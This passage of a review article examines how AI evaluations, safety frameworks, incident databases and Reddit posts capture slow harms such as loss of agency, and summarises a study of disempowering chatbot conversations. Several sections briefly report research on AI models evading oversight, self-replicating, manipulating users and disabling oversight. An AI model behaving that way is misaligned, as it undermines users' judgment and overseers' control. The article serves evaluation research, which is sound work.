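None of this measures how well evaluations cover loss of agency, epistemic degradation or erosion of institutional trust. Reuel and colleagues took their dimensions from a 2023 taxonomy by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, which separates evaluations of a model on its own from evaluations of its effects on people and society. Reuel and colleagues left out the second group, which includes trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, because those effects depend on how people use a model and a developer can't fully assess them before deployment. Leaving them out was a sensible way to keep the audit fair to developers, but it means a company could score 3 on all seven dimensions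 without having checked whether people who use its chatbot for advice on benefits still form their own views.

Companies don't always start with the easiest tests. Google DeepMind has run experiments with human participants on whether its models can manipulate people, which is considerably harder than reporting electricity use. Companies that skip the easier tests may plausibly skip the harder ones too, but this can't be assumed.

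### What developers worry about

Reuel and colleagues looked mostly at well-known developers. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected model cards from Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can upload a model. Model cards are short documents that describe a model's uses and limits. Of the 461,181 cards on the platform in July 2024, 64,116 had a section on risks or limitations. In 52,983 of those sections, the developer had left the template's default prompt for details of the risks. Only 2,672 cards had a risk section that was not an exact copy of another one.

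The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract the risks that developers named and sort them into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They sorted 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm, in the same way, and compared both sets with the 967 risks that the Repository then contained. The table shows the four domains with the clearest differences. Each figure is a share of all risks or incidents in that source.

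| Domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the risks developers named, and technical failure made up 37%. Together, these categories accounted for about half of recorded incidents. Misinformation made up 10% of the risks developers named and 13% of incidents.

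Of the audits discussed here, this one comes closest to measuring attention to a slow harm, and 0.6% is very little. Even that figure overstates the attention, because the domain includes warnings against relying on a model in sensitive fields such as healthcare. A card's warning not to treat the model as a doctor is useful, but the card's author probably wasn't thinking about a person who gradually stops making decisions over two years. Erosion of institutional trust doesn't appear in the results because the Repository has no subdomain for it.

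Rao and colleagues counted 37,401 mentions of risks, including repeats, so when thousands of people upload modified versions of a popular model and copy its risk section, each copy counts. The 44% for discrimination and toxicity may therefore depend heavily on a few widely copied paragraphs. Most of these developers are also very different from OpenAI or Google, and may be individuals who spent a couple of days adapting someone else's model.

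Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. For malicious use, this is convincing about developers, who give it 4% of their attention although it accounts for 22% of recorded incidents. The gap is much smaller for researchers, who give it 17%. The argument also assumes that attention to a harm should roughly match its share of recorded incidents, which doesn't work for slow harms. Rao and colleagues recognise this when they defend researchers' interest in human agency as forward-looking, because systemic harms take longer to appear and seldom make the news. For the same reason, the 2% of incidents involving overreliance and agency can't show how common the harm is, or that the 0.6% of attention developers give it is about right.

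### What the standard benchmarks test

The audits above compare reports with lists that researchers wrote. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, instead used a regulator's list, from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The Code names 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as help with cyberattacks) and 9 propensities (things it tends to do, such as make up facts). The team counted how many questions in popular benchmarks test for each.

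The researchers reviewed public documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find which benchmarks the companies reported. They chose five of these, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ, a test of social bias. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions. Experts labelled 597 questions by hand, and the team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that agreed with the experts most closely, to label the rest. A question could receive several labels.

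On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for a tendency to hallucinate, which means presenting false information as fact, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. These averages, from the revised version of August 2025, give each benchmark equal weight regardless of length. When all the questions are counted together, hallucination accounts for 54%, and discriminatory bias replaces unreliable performance in second place at 29%. Nearly all of the bias questions come from one long, specialised test, BBQ, so this ranking does not show that bias is a priority across the field.

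The hallucination figure is less reassuring than it looks because most of those questions come from MMLU, where the label usually means only that a wrong answer to an exam question would be a false statement. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing something with making it up. The label also has little to do with epistemic degradation. A model could correctly answer a benchmark question about the savings limit for housing benefit, but that wouldn't show whether the members of a tenants' group chat had stopped opening the official guidance.

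Some of the labels are also doubtful. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of hallucination. The questions are mostly academic, and it is hard to see how three-quarters of them could reveal harmful tendencies. Only 30 of the 597 questions that experts labelled came from this benchmark, so Gemini's good agreement with the experts doesn't show that these labels are right.

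Manipulation is the part of the Code closest to loss of agency. Gemini classified 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, as tests of a model's capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Yet Prandi and colleagues report that the benchmarks cover 88.2% of the Code's broader risk of harmful manipulation. They treated hallucination, bias, misalignment and the processing of images or audio as components of the risk, then added up the questions under each label, so a question with two of the labels counts twice. The Code has no official mapping from capabilities to risks, so the team had to make one, but theirs counts a geometry question about a diagram as evidence on manipulation. The 642 questions are a better guide, but they have fixed answers, so they can't show whether a model changed anyone's mind.

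### What "zero coverage" means

*Bench-2-CoP* found no questions in six public benchmarks about three capabilities: evading human oversight, an AI system copying or improving itself, and carrying out AI research. It also found none about the propensities to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. Prandi and colleagues write that there is no standardised method to detect the three capabilities, but this claim goes beyond their evidence, which covers only those six benchmarks.

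The choice of benchmarks explains part of the result. The team left out coding tests, including some that four of the five companies reported, although coding is a large part of AI research. They found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but they had left out SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge, which they list as used by both OpenAI and Anthropic. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor way to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Evaluators usually test this by giving the model a computer and watching what it does.

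Tests of this second kind already existed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in November 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a test of the skills a model would need to replicate itself, in April 2025. Apollo Research, another evaluator, had tested several companies' models for attempts to disable oversight. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies use outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo, but argue that this work, which is often confidential, is not part of a standard public system of accountability. Their complaint is fair, but it concerns transparency rather than whether anyone runs the tests.

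Companies have added tests since August 2025, some of which relate to agency. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its baseline safety tests for new models. Google DeepMind's safety framework led it to develop a way to test manipulation on people.

### Which dangers company frameworks track

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities they consider most dangerous and the safeguards they will apply if a model reaches a given level of those capabilities. The frameworks show which test results could delay or restrict a release, but they don't list every test a company runs.

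Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area of machine learning research and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). Google DeepMind (2025) announced the manipulation category in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

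A company can't test for manipulation with a list of questions, so Google DeepMind (2026) recruited people. Researchers first measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to one of three groups: one that doesn't use AI, one that talks to a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, and one that talks to a model with less explicit steering. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again and give participants a chance to act on them. The researchers assess both efficacy (whether manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model tries it).

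This study comes much closer to measuring loss of agency than anything in the six benchmarks. If a chatbot talked a claimant out of appealing against a refusal, a study like this could in principle detect the change and compare it with what happens when people don't use AI. It is limited partly by the framework, which classes manipulation as misuse and so, like the EU Code, leaves out the claimant who simply comes to depend on a chatbot. An experiment that compares attitudes before and after an intervention would also probably miss a habit that takes two years to form.

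OpenAI has moved in the other direction by dropping persuasion from the risks it tracks. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 revision tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now handles persuasion through usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Under the revision, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, substantially new compared with existing technology, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It would be hard for slow harms to meet these conditions. Loss of agency, for example, is hard to measure and never instantaneous, and it would count as irremediable only if people couldn't recover the habit of deciding for themselves.

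In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set thresholds for weapons capabilities and autonomous AI research and development, and kept cyber operations under review. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but set no threshold for persuasion, saying that people didn't yet understand the capability well enough.

These positions are as of particular dates, and companies change them often. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, according to a commentary on the latest one, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). All three companies also signed the EU Code, which requires them to assess harmful manipulation whether or not their own frameworks mention it.

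None of the three frameworks has a category for trust in institutions or treats a decline in how well people check their beliefs as a danger in itself. A decent argument for this is that a framework is meant to stop a catastrophe, and one that tracked every harm would be hard to enforce. The argument is weaker if the company behind the framework has no other process for deciding whether its products worsen people's judgment.

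### Why the gaps exist

A developer may leave a harm out of its evaluations because no good measure exists, because measuring it is a low priority, or because the results could cause embarrassment or legal trouble. The most direct evidence comes from ten interviews by Reuel and colleagues with people who work on evaluations: five at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The interviewers showed them charts of the gaps in coverage and asked them why the gaps existed.

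Interviews with ten people recruited through professional contacts, seven of them in the United States, can suggest explanations but can't show how common each one is. The interview guide also offered time, legal risk, reputational harm and resources as examples of barriers to reporting, so an interviewee's mention of reputation is weaker evidence than it would be if unprompted.

One explanation for the gaps in company reporting is a lack of good measures. An interviewee who evaluates models at a company said that most social impacts lack meaningful tests and that new ones take a very long time to design. Another, at a university, said there are no evaluations for bias because bias depends so much on context. But outside researchers have published hundreds of bias evaluations, and one of them, BBQ, has more than 58,000 questions. These may be poor tests, but a company that wanted to report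 something could use them. Reuel and colleagues also partly attribute companies' silence about data workers to a lack of reliable methods. This isn't very convincing, because a company can find out what its contractors pay, and the paper lists several existing standards for fair work.

Difficulty is a much stronger explanation for the gaps in testing for slow harms. Anthropic said it set no threshold for persuasion because persuasion was poorly understood, and Google DeepMind still calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory". A test of manipulation needs human participants, a comparison group and a way to separate manipulation from good advice that changes someone's mind. A test of trust in institutions would also need to separate the effects of one model from those of everything else in the news. But difficulty can't fully explain the gap for persuasion, because OpenAI tested GPT-4o for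 it in 2024 and rated the model borderline medium, higher than in any other category of its framework, before dropping the category the following year.

Environmental reporting provides the best evidence that developers give some evaluations low priority, because they used to do it. Meta averaged 2.75 out of 3 on this dimension across its releases, so a lack of methods cannot explain the fall in reporting since 2023. An interviewee at a company told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The untouched templates on Hugging Face suggest something similar for small developers. A few may have considered the risks and decided they had nothing to add, but that probably doesn't account for all 52,983 templates.

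**Reputational or legal exposure.** An interviewee at another company said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies didn't want to look bad. The interviewee who spoke about business metrics also said bias is something "we downplay" in the current political climate. These accounts are candid but come from two people and are difficult to check from outside. When a report omits a harm, a reader can't tell whether the company skipped the test or ran it and didn't publish the result. Reuel and colleagues asked interviewees about unpublished evaluations but give no figure for how many there are.

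Reputation can also make companies test more. Interviewees attributed the relatively good coverage of sensitive content to companies' fear of bad publicity. A screenshot of a chatbot using a slur can embarrass its developer within an hour, but no screenshot can show that a claimant has gradually stopped forming opinions. If the interviewees are right, this fear leads companies to focus their tests on harms that are easy to see in a single output, so slow harms get less testing even if no company has anything to hide.

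The explanations call for different remedies. If developers fear liability, legal protection for honest reporting might help, as Reuel and colleagues suggest. If developers give testing low priority, the obvious remedy is a legal requirement, and the remark about regulation forcing companies to test implies that this would work. That remark also complicates the criticism of compliance testing, because some of these companies might have tested less without the requirement, and there is little sign that they would have used the time to study agency or trust. But a requirement doesn't create a way to measure a harm where none exists. If a regulator told companies to test for erosion of institutional trust, most would probably just state that they take the issue seriously, which Reuel and colleagues would score as a 1.

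## Incident databases and users' own reports of harm

Audits of evaluations show what developers test for. To find what the tests missed, researchers can start with harms that people have already reported. The main sources are three public incident databases, which depend heavily on news coverage, and online posts in which people describe their own experiences with AI.

### How the databases collect cases

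The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can nominate a published report, such as a news article or an academic paper, and the Collaborative also looks for new cases itself. In June 2023 the database held more than 2,500 reports on about 540 incidents, according to *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023). More than 99% of the reports were in English.

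People also review each case in the AIAAIC repository. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* reports that by 2024 the repository contained more than 1,500 incidents and issues, based on an estimated 10,000 or more media, legal, research and other reports. AIAAIC defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Taken literally, "sudden" excludes gradual harms, such as the case of the benefits claimant who stops making decisions over two years.

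The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger than the other two databases and defines an incident more broadly. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers of harms that people discuss on Reddit, reports that the monitor uses language models to find cases in international news and had catalogued more than 17,000 by 2026.

Totals from different databases are hard to compare. Hoffmann and Frase found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both showed a steep rise in incidents but gave very different numbers, probably because they define harm and collect cases differently.

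### How the databases classify harm

Hoffmann and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed the CSET AI Harm Framework from the center's experience annotating about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database over a year. Under the framework, a case counts as AI harm only if a person, place or thing was harmed, or could have been, and the harm links directly to the behaviour of an AI system. The link is direct if the harm would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently.

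Two transport accidents show when an incident counts as an AI harm. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied the brakes after maintenance. The train used AI, but the AI did not contribute to the crash, so this was not an AI harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, which was an AI harm because the car's model had struggled to recognise someone crossing outside a marked crossing as a pedestrian.

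The framework then divides harms into tangible and intangible. An outsider can observe and verify a tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or property damage. Intangible harms, which nobody can observe directly, include psychological harm, reputational damage and loss of trust. Both kinds occurred when the Dutch tax authority relied on a risk model and wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The resulting debts were a tangible harm, and the model's bias against immigrant families was an intangible one.

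Cases are also classified by whether the harm occurred. Suppose low sunlight stops a self-driving car from detecting a red light. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same fault could plausibly injure someone later. The benefits claimant's €900 loss is a tangible harm event.

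The framework is less useful for intangible harms, and CSET's annotators disagreed about them more often. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following an official's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might say it caused the fans or the official emotional distress.

When Hoffmann and Frase applied the framework to the AI Incident Database, they recorded only three types of intangible harm: detrimental content such as misinformation, discrimination, and violations of rights or democratic norms. They chose these types partly because they were common in the database and fairly easy to assess. They also stopped separating actual from possible intangible harm because the reports seldom gave enough detail. These are sensible ways to get consistent data, but they leave no category for the harm to a claimant who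 has lost the habit of making decisions. The claimant would also struggle to meet the direct-link test, because no single conversation made much difference to them.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses 13 categories of harm, ten based on CSET's taxonomy and three new ones: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language-model system built and run by Arcola AI reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and rates the severity of harm in each category on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. An incident can score in several categories.

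The epistemic category records harm to people's beliefs and knowledge separately, which CSET's list did not. But the scale rates individual incidents, and MIT acknowledges that it does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. The tracker could therefore rate the tenants' wrong savings limit if a newspaper reported it, but not their loss of the habit of checking. The lowest level, "negligible", also covers both trivial harm and no reported harm, so a negligible epistemic rating may mean only that the journalist didn't mention epistemic harm.

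AIAAIC developed its taxonomy more collaboratively. More than 25 volunteers answered an open call in 2023 and met at least every two weeks. They surveyed about 50 users of the repository, compared existing taxonomies and human rights charters, and asked outside experts for comments. They then labelled real cases with a purpose-built tool, looked for cases on which labellers disagreed, and revised the definitions week by week. The resulting taxonomy has nine main categories and 69 subcategories.

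The volunteers deliberately limited the taxonomy to near-term, documented harms, and wrote it for the public, journalists and campaign groups as well as specialists. They wanted, among other things, to help people recognise and report violations. This could improve the databases, since people are probably more likely to report a harm they can name. But a list based largely on documented cases will tend to leave out harms that nobody has documented.

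### Who generative AI has hurt, and how

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, went through the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository by hand and found 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD monitor because software selects its cases. For each incident they recorded who suffered, up to two harms, and every contributing failure. If a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong.

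The largest of the 12 harm categories was autonomy, with 178 cases, but only one was a loss of autonomy or agency as such. Of the rest, 108 were impersonation or identity theft, and 69 were violations of copyright or of people's rights over their own likeness. Political and economic harm came next, with 106 cases, of which 95 were political manipulation or interference and four were loss of trust in institutions. Misinformation had 84 cases, including six of eroded trust in public information. The team coded only one case as a loss of benefits or entitlements, the type of harm that the claimant's missing €900 would fall under.

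Failures in how people used the systems were the most common, contributing to 301 incidents, compared with 118 for failures in development and evaluation, 112 for design and nine for release. Malicious use alone accounted for 198, and much of it involved deepfakes: executives' voices that fraudsters used to steal from companies, invented statements by politicians, and sexual images of people who had not consented. Hallucination contributed to 56. Some incidents combined failures, as when a model invented legal cases and lawyers submitted them to a court without checking.

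Most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system. In all but one of the autonomy cases, the victim was not the user. Li and colleagues describe this as a breakdown of accountability, because the people who choose to use generative AI take little of the risk. They contrast their result with De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues' analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, which found that most incidents harmed the user.

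The point about accountability is convincing for deepfakes, but as a general claim about who bears the risk, it depends on which harms people report. The victim of a deepfake knows that something is wrong, has good reason to complain, and has a story that is easy to tell in a newspaper. But a user who defers to a chatbot more each month may not think anything is wrong. Li and colleagues recognise that harms that accumulate are unlikely to appear in either database because both treat an incident as a single event. They also avoided guessing at the long-term effects of the incidents they coded, which kept the coding disciplined but left those effects unrecorded.

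### Incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 of these from the OECD monitor, which Li and colleagues had rejected as a source. They gave each incident one code for harm to the child, one for harm to the wider population, and one for the failure most directly involved.

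Sexualisation and sexual exploitation made up 447 of the incidents, about a third. Another 409 involved psychological harm, including 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. The autonomy category had 135 cases, but these were mostly losses of rights and freedoms, such as wrongful discipline at school.

Jiao and colleagues attributed only 196 incidents (15%) mainly to the model's technical behaviour, such as unreliability or hallucination. They attributed 779 to how organisations deployed, designed or governed the product, 297 to misuse, and 59 to the handling of private data. From this, they argue that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm, and they describe three cases in detail.

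In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to turn ordinary photos of female classmates into fake nude images. The girls had never used the app, so age checks or warnings for users could not have protected them. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student who had it. The detector's mistake was ordinary, but nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. In a third case, a 14-year-old formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single reply breaking a safety rule. A test that scores replies one at a time would therefore miss the harm.

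The last case matters most for slow harms because it shows a mismatch between the length of a test and the time a harm takes to develop. The other two are weaker evidence against benchmarks. A test of whether an image generator will undress people in photos is easy to design and would have been relevant in Almendralejo. An accuracy test of the weapons detector would have measured its rate of false alarms, though not how the school would respond to them.

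The paper's title is also stronger than its data can support. Jiao and colleagues ran no benchmarks and did not record whether the systems involved had passed any, so they infer what testing missed from the type of failure. Their most common failure code, "violation of contextual norms", covers 398 incidents, including some that a better test could find. For example, *The Washington Post* tested Snapchat's chatbot and found that it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

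They also report that harm to one child often connects to harm across a population. The connection may well be real, especially when images spread around a school, but their method called for coding every incident at both levels, which would have produced the connection anyway. Only two of the 1,331 incidents lack a population-level code, and even the 14-year-old's death is also coded as damage to public health.

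### What Reddit users report

Rowe and colleagues wanted to find harms that journalists and experts had not heard about. They built their categories from Reddit posts rather than an existing taxonomy, and used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite for most of the reading.

They began with 90 subreddits, Reddit's topic-based forums, that they knew contained discussions of AI harm. They labelled a small sample of posts by hand and used it to write instructions for the model. The model then checked two months of posts from across Reddit, and the team picked the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of posts about AI harm. From these they collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. They removed posts under 50 words and used the model to find the remaining posts about AI harm, which left about 575,000. They preferred to let in some irrelevant posts rather than lose unusual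 ones.

The team then used the model to derive categories from the posts. The model summarised each post in two or three sentences and extracted short concepts from the summary, such as "API token leaks" or "sycophancy and excessive agreement". It then merged the concepts in batches of 200, removing duplicates, until 43,000 were left. The team ranked these by how many posts each came from, gave the model the top 20,000 in a single prompt, and asked it to arrange them in two levels. This produced 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Finally, the model assigned each post to every category that clearly applied. The computing cost about $3,500 in total.

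Rowe and colleagues report an average of 4.89 concepts per post and 1.6 million concepts overall, but at that average, 575,000 posts would give 2.8 million. The smaller total fits an earlier run on about 327,000 posts from 12 months, so it is probably left over from that run. The cut from 43,000 concepts to 20,000 matters more than this discrepancy. It removed the least common concepts before the model built the categories, so a harm that only a few people had described had little chance of getting a category.

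User frustration was the biggest category and applied to 45% of the posts. Many of these posts were routine complaints about slow or annoying products, which few other taxonomies would include as harms. Hallucinations and other inaccuracies came second with 16%, followed by psychological distress with 14%.

Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit list with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository and judged that it fully covered 13, partly covered eight, and missed three: concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. They conclude that the method reliably finds all the well-documented harms of human-AI interaction. That conclusion is generous, since the list only partly covered loss of human agency.

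Agency counts as partly covered only because the team matched it loosely to AI agents that act without permission, companies that offer no human support, and addiction, dependency and over-reliance. When an agent deletes a user's files, the user loses control of a computer but not the ability to form their own judgments. Only the dependency subcategory is a close match, because its definition includes impaired independent problem-solving. The team counted pollution of the information ecosystem as fully covered, based on low-quality AI content and biased recommendations, but neither covers people who stop checking what they read.

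The Reddit list also included harms that the MIT list lacked. Delivery drivers complained about unpredictable pay algorithms, and other users found that companies had trained models on their data without meaningful consent. Office workers described managers who ordered them to use AI and left them to make it work.

The most distinctive new category is grief when a company discontinues or changes an AI companion (about 8,500 posts, or 1.5%). These posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Some users wrote as if bereaved, while others rejected the idea that they had lost a friend and said they only wanted to choose their chatbot's tone. Rowe and colleagues could see these changes within days, much faster than anyone could revise an expert taxonomy.

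This finding is also relevant to slow harms, which may go unreported until something changes suddenly. People had formed these attachments over months, but the posts surged when OpenAI abruptly withdrew GPT-4o. If OpenAI had kept the model, many of the same people might have been just as dependent on it and had no reason to write about it.

### Asking people to imagine harms

Incident records and posts exist only after someone has reported a harm. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, propose a way to anticipate harms earlier by asking ordinary people what could go wrong. They used GPT-4 to generate 40 short fictional scenarios, or vignettes, about AI in disease diagnosis and hiring, and then refined the wording. Each described one of five kinds of bias from the point of view of one of four parties, such as a patient, a developer or a company. One kind was deployment bias, in which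 an organisation uses a system in a setting it wasn't designed for, often by letting it decide without human help.

After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, 251 students at two European universities each read two vignettes and chose up to two harms from a list. GPT-4 answered the same questions for every vignette. The researchers put the most common answers in a grid called an ethical matrix, with a row for each party and a column for each bias. For patients, the most common answer was usually damage to health and well-being, and for job applicants it was lost opportunities. When the vignette described deployment bias in hiring, 56% of the answers about developers included loss of agency or control.

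The grid gives developers specific questions to ask while they can still change a design. But it records what people think might happen, and most participants were science and technology students, not doctors or recruiters. The links to particular biases are tentative, as Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge, because each vignette had only about 16 responses and the statistical threshold was lenient.

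In principle, this method could identify slow harms better than a database, because participants can think of a harm without having experienced it. A vignette could describe a claimant who asks a chatbot about every decision for two years. But Tantalaki and colleagues removed "social system" harms from the list of answers because they are diffuse and hard to trace to a specific design decision. Participants could choose harms to a particular hospital or company, but they had no option for a wider loss of public trust in institutions.

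### Harms that nobody reports

Most of the database incidents that Li and colleagues studied harmed someone other than the user, while more than 70% of the Reddit posts described harm to the person writing. The table compares how often each study recorded the three slow harms and concentration of power. The counts use each study's closest labels, and one incident or post can have several labels.

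| Harm | Li and colleagues, 499 incidents | Rowe and colleagues, about 575,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of agency | 1 agency loss, 1 over-reliance, 1 addiction | 19,100 addiction, dependency and over-reliance |
| Epistemic degradation | 10 polluted information ecosystem, 6 eroded trust in public information | 12,623 unlabelled or low-quality AI content |
| Erosion of institutional trust | 4 institutional trust loss | 2,087 political disinformation, whose definition mentions trust in democratic institutions |
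| Concentration of power | None | No category |

Dependency is the main exception to the general silence, appearing in about 3% of the Reddit posts. Some people notice that they rely on AI too much and want to talk about it. That doesn't mean 3% of users have the problem, because the team chose subreddits for their high share of posts about AI harm, and its starting list included r/ChatbotAddiction. People who are content to let a chatbot decide for them are unlikely to post in these subreddits.

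The other slow harms are harder to notice and connect to AI. The tenants have no reason to report a figure they believe, and claimants who receive refusal letters blame the benefits office. If those claimants complained on Reddit, they probably wouldn't mention a chatbot, and the filter was designed to exclude posts that don't refer to an AI tool. A journalist covering the story would probably write about the office too.

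Concentration of power has no obvious victim to report it. Rowe and colleagues found some posts about it, but too few to form a category, and they note that people struggle to connect large-scale harms to a particular product. Jiao and colleagues never used their code for market distortion and monopolisation, although one would expect few examples among incidents involving children. They also never used their code for eroded trust in public information.

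News coverage also skews the record, because editors prefer stories with an identifiable victim and a recent event. This favours deepfakes and wrongful arrests over habits that form slowly. Li and colleagues add that employees and students often hide their use of AI, and that companies have little incentive to publish problems they find during development. The databases also rely heavily on English-language sources, which probably leaves out many cases in non-English-speaking countries. A second database doesn't correct for any of this if it draws on the same newspapers.

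Reddit posts don't go through editors, but the site's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. A claimant who asks for help at a community centre may never use it. The study also left out comments, where someone might have confirmed or disputed a story, and nobody checked whether the events in the posts had happened.

For these reasons, case counts are a poor guide to which harms matter most. A company that used them to set its testing priorities would study deepfakes and product complaints, and might conclude that loss of trust in institutions was too rare to test for. The sources are much better at showing that a kind of harm exists. One well-described case is enough to justify a new category or test. For example, the death of the Character.AI user justifies testing whole conversations instead of single replies.

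Jiao and colleagues suggest linking repeated incidents over time so that databases can record cumulative harm. This would help where the same product keeps appearing in reports of compulsive use, but not in the case of the tenants, because there are no reports to link.

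## Conversation logs as evidence of lost agency

Unlike incident databases and Reddit posts, chatbot companies' logs include conversations that nobody complained about. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for signs that users were losing control of their beliefs and decisions.

### Defining disempowerment

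Under their definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions are out of line with those values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions. "Situational" means that the definition takes a person's circumstances as given, so even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense. Values here are lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences.

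The main example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the area is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. Or the person might know the facts and care about the forest, but come under pressure in the conversation to put economic needs first, which would distort their value judgment. Or they might understand the situation and still want to protect the forest, but be short of time and ask the chatbot to draft a public comment. If the comment misstates their position, their action no longer fits their values. The example also works in reverse, with a chatbot talking a supporter of the development into opposing it.

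Sharma and colleagues exclude several things that resemble lost agency. Losing a skill doesn't count unless people need the skill to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on it. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is therefore no less empowered. Deference alone doesn't count either, since children reasonably defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to follow someone else's lead. Nor does living in a world that doesn't match one's values, as when someone wants close friendships but their friends have moved away.

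The definition also concerns outcomes rather than abilities, so it differs from loss of agency as a reduced ability to form one's own judgments. The person with the misleading public comment was disempowered on this occasion, even though they could still write their own next time. The claimant who wanted to appeal on principle, but dropped the idea when a chatbot said that appeals seldom paid, fits the definition well. The claimant who spent two years asking a chatbot about everything fits it less well. If the answers were accurate and the resulting decisions suited that claimant's values, they would count as disempowered only if they had lost the ability to judge what mattered to them.

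### From definition to count

A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, and it is hard to tell from one whether a chatbot distorted someone's view or changed it with a good argument. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could disempower someone, even if it didn't. They compare this with seeing a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health. This creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

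They rated three kinds of potential. Reality distortion potential arises when the chatbot's answers could give the user false beliefs. Value judgment distortion potential arises when users hand moral judgments to the chatbot, and action distortion potential arises when they hand over decisions or actions that involve their values. The last two measure delegation, so a user who asks Claude to write a difficult message to a parent could score for action distortion potential even if the message expresses exactly what they meant.

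The team rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. For action distortion, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, regularly handing over significant but separate decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions across different parts of life is severe. The team also rated four "amplifying factors", which don't count as disempowerment but might make it more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or a recent bereavement.

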